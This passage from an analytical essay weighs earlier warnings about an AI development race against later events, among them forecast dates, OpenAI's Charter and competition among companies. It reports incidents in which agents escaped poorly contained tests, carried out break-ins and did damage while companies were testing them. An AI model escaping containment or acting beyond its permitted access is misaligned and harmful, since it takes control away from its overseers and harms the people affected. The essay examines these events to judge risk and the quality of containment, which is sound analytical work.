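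Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". This accusation is more relevant to the conduct claim than the break-ins are, because Coxon had seen both companies from inside, but it is still general.

Developers lost control of agents during testing, so the incidents bore out warnings that this could happen. But the incidents alone can't establish the full accident claim, which is that competition made such accidents more likely. They show even less about whether an accident will be catastrophic, which remains untested. Anyone who says the summer proved the whole fear right is making the same mistake as Sacks, who treated evidence about one prediction as if it settled several.

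### What the warnings got wrong

The clearest error was to expect a single leader far ahead of everyone else. This error affected practical plans as well as forecasts. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, but that promise offers little guidance when several companies are about equally close.

Some predicted dates also passed. An event that the scenario *AI 2027* placed two years ahead would take 32 to 37 months at the slower pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for 2025. The original dates were too early, although most AI forecasters have expected progress later than it came. Predictions that the first models beyond GPT-4 would probably bring catastrophe were wrong by a wider margin.

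Another error was to expect competition to override every other motive. OpenAI shelved a model even though rivals were close behind, and most safety teams survived. Predictions that companies would release whatever they had or abandon safety have failed, but the more modest prediction that they do less for safety than they would without rivals has not.

The least noticed mistake was about when the danger begins. Toner's testimony was about launch dates, and the pause letter was about training bigger models. In most of the game theory, harm follows release, although Emery-Xu and colleagues did consider dangerous tests during the race. In 2026, agents did damage while companies were testing them. A longer test gives poorly contained agents more time to escape, so another month of testing could have made the break-ins worse. Testing time is therefore an incomplete leading indicator. Observers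 would also need to know how well companies contain the systems they test, and whether someone stops the test when the first system escapes.
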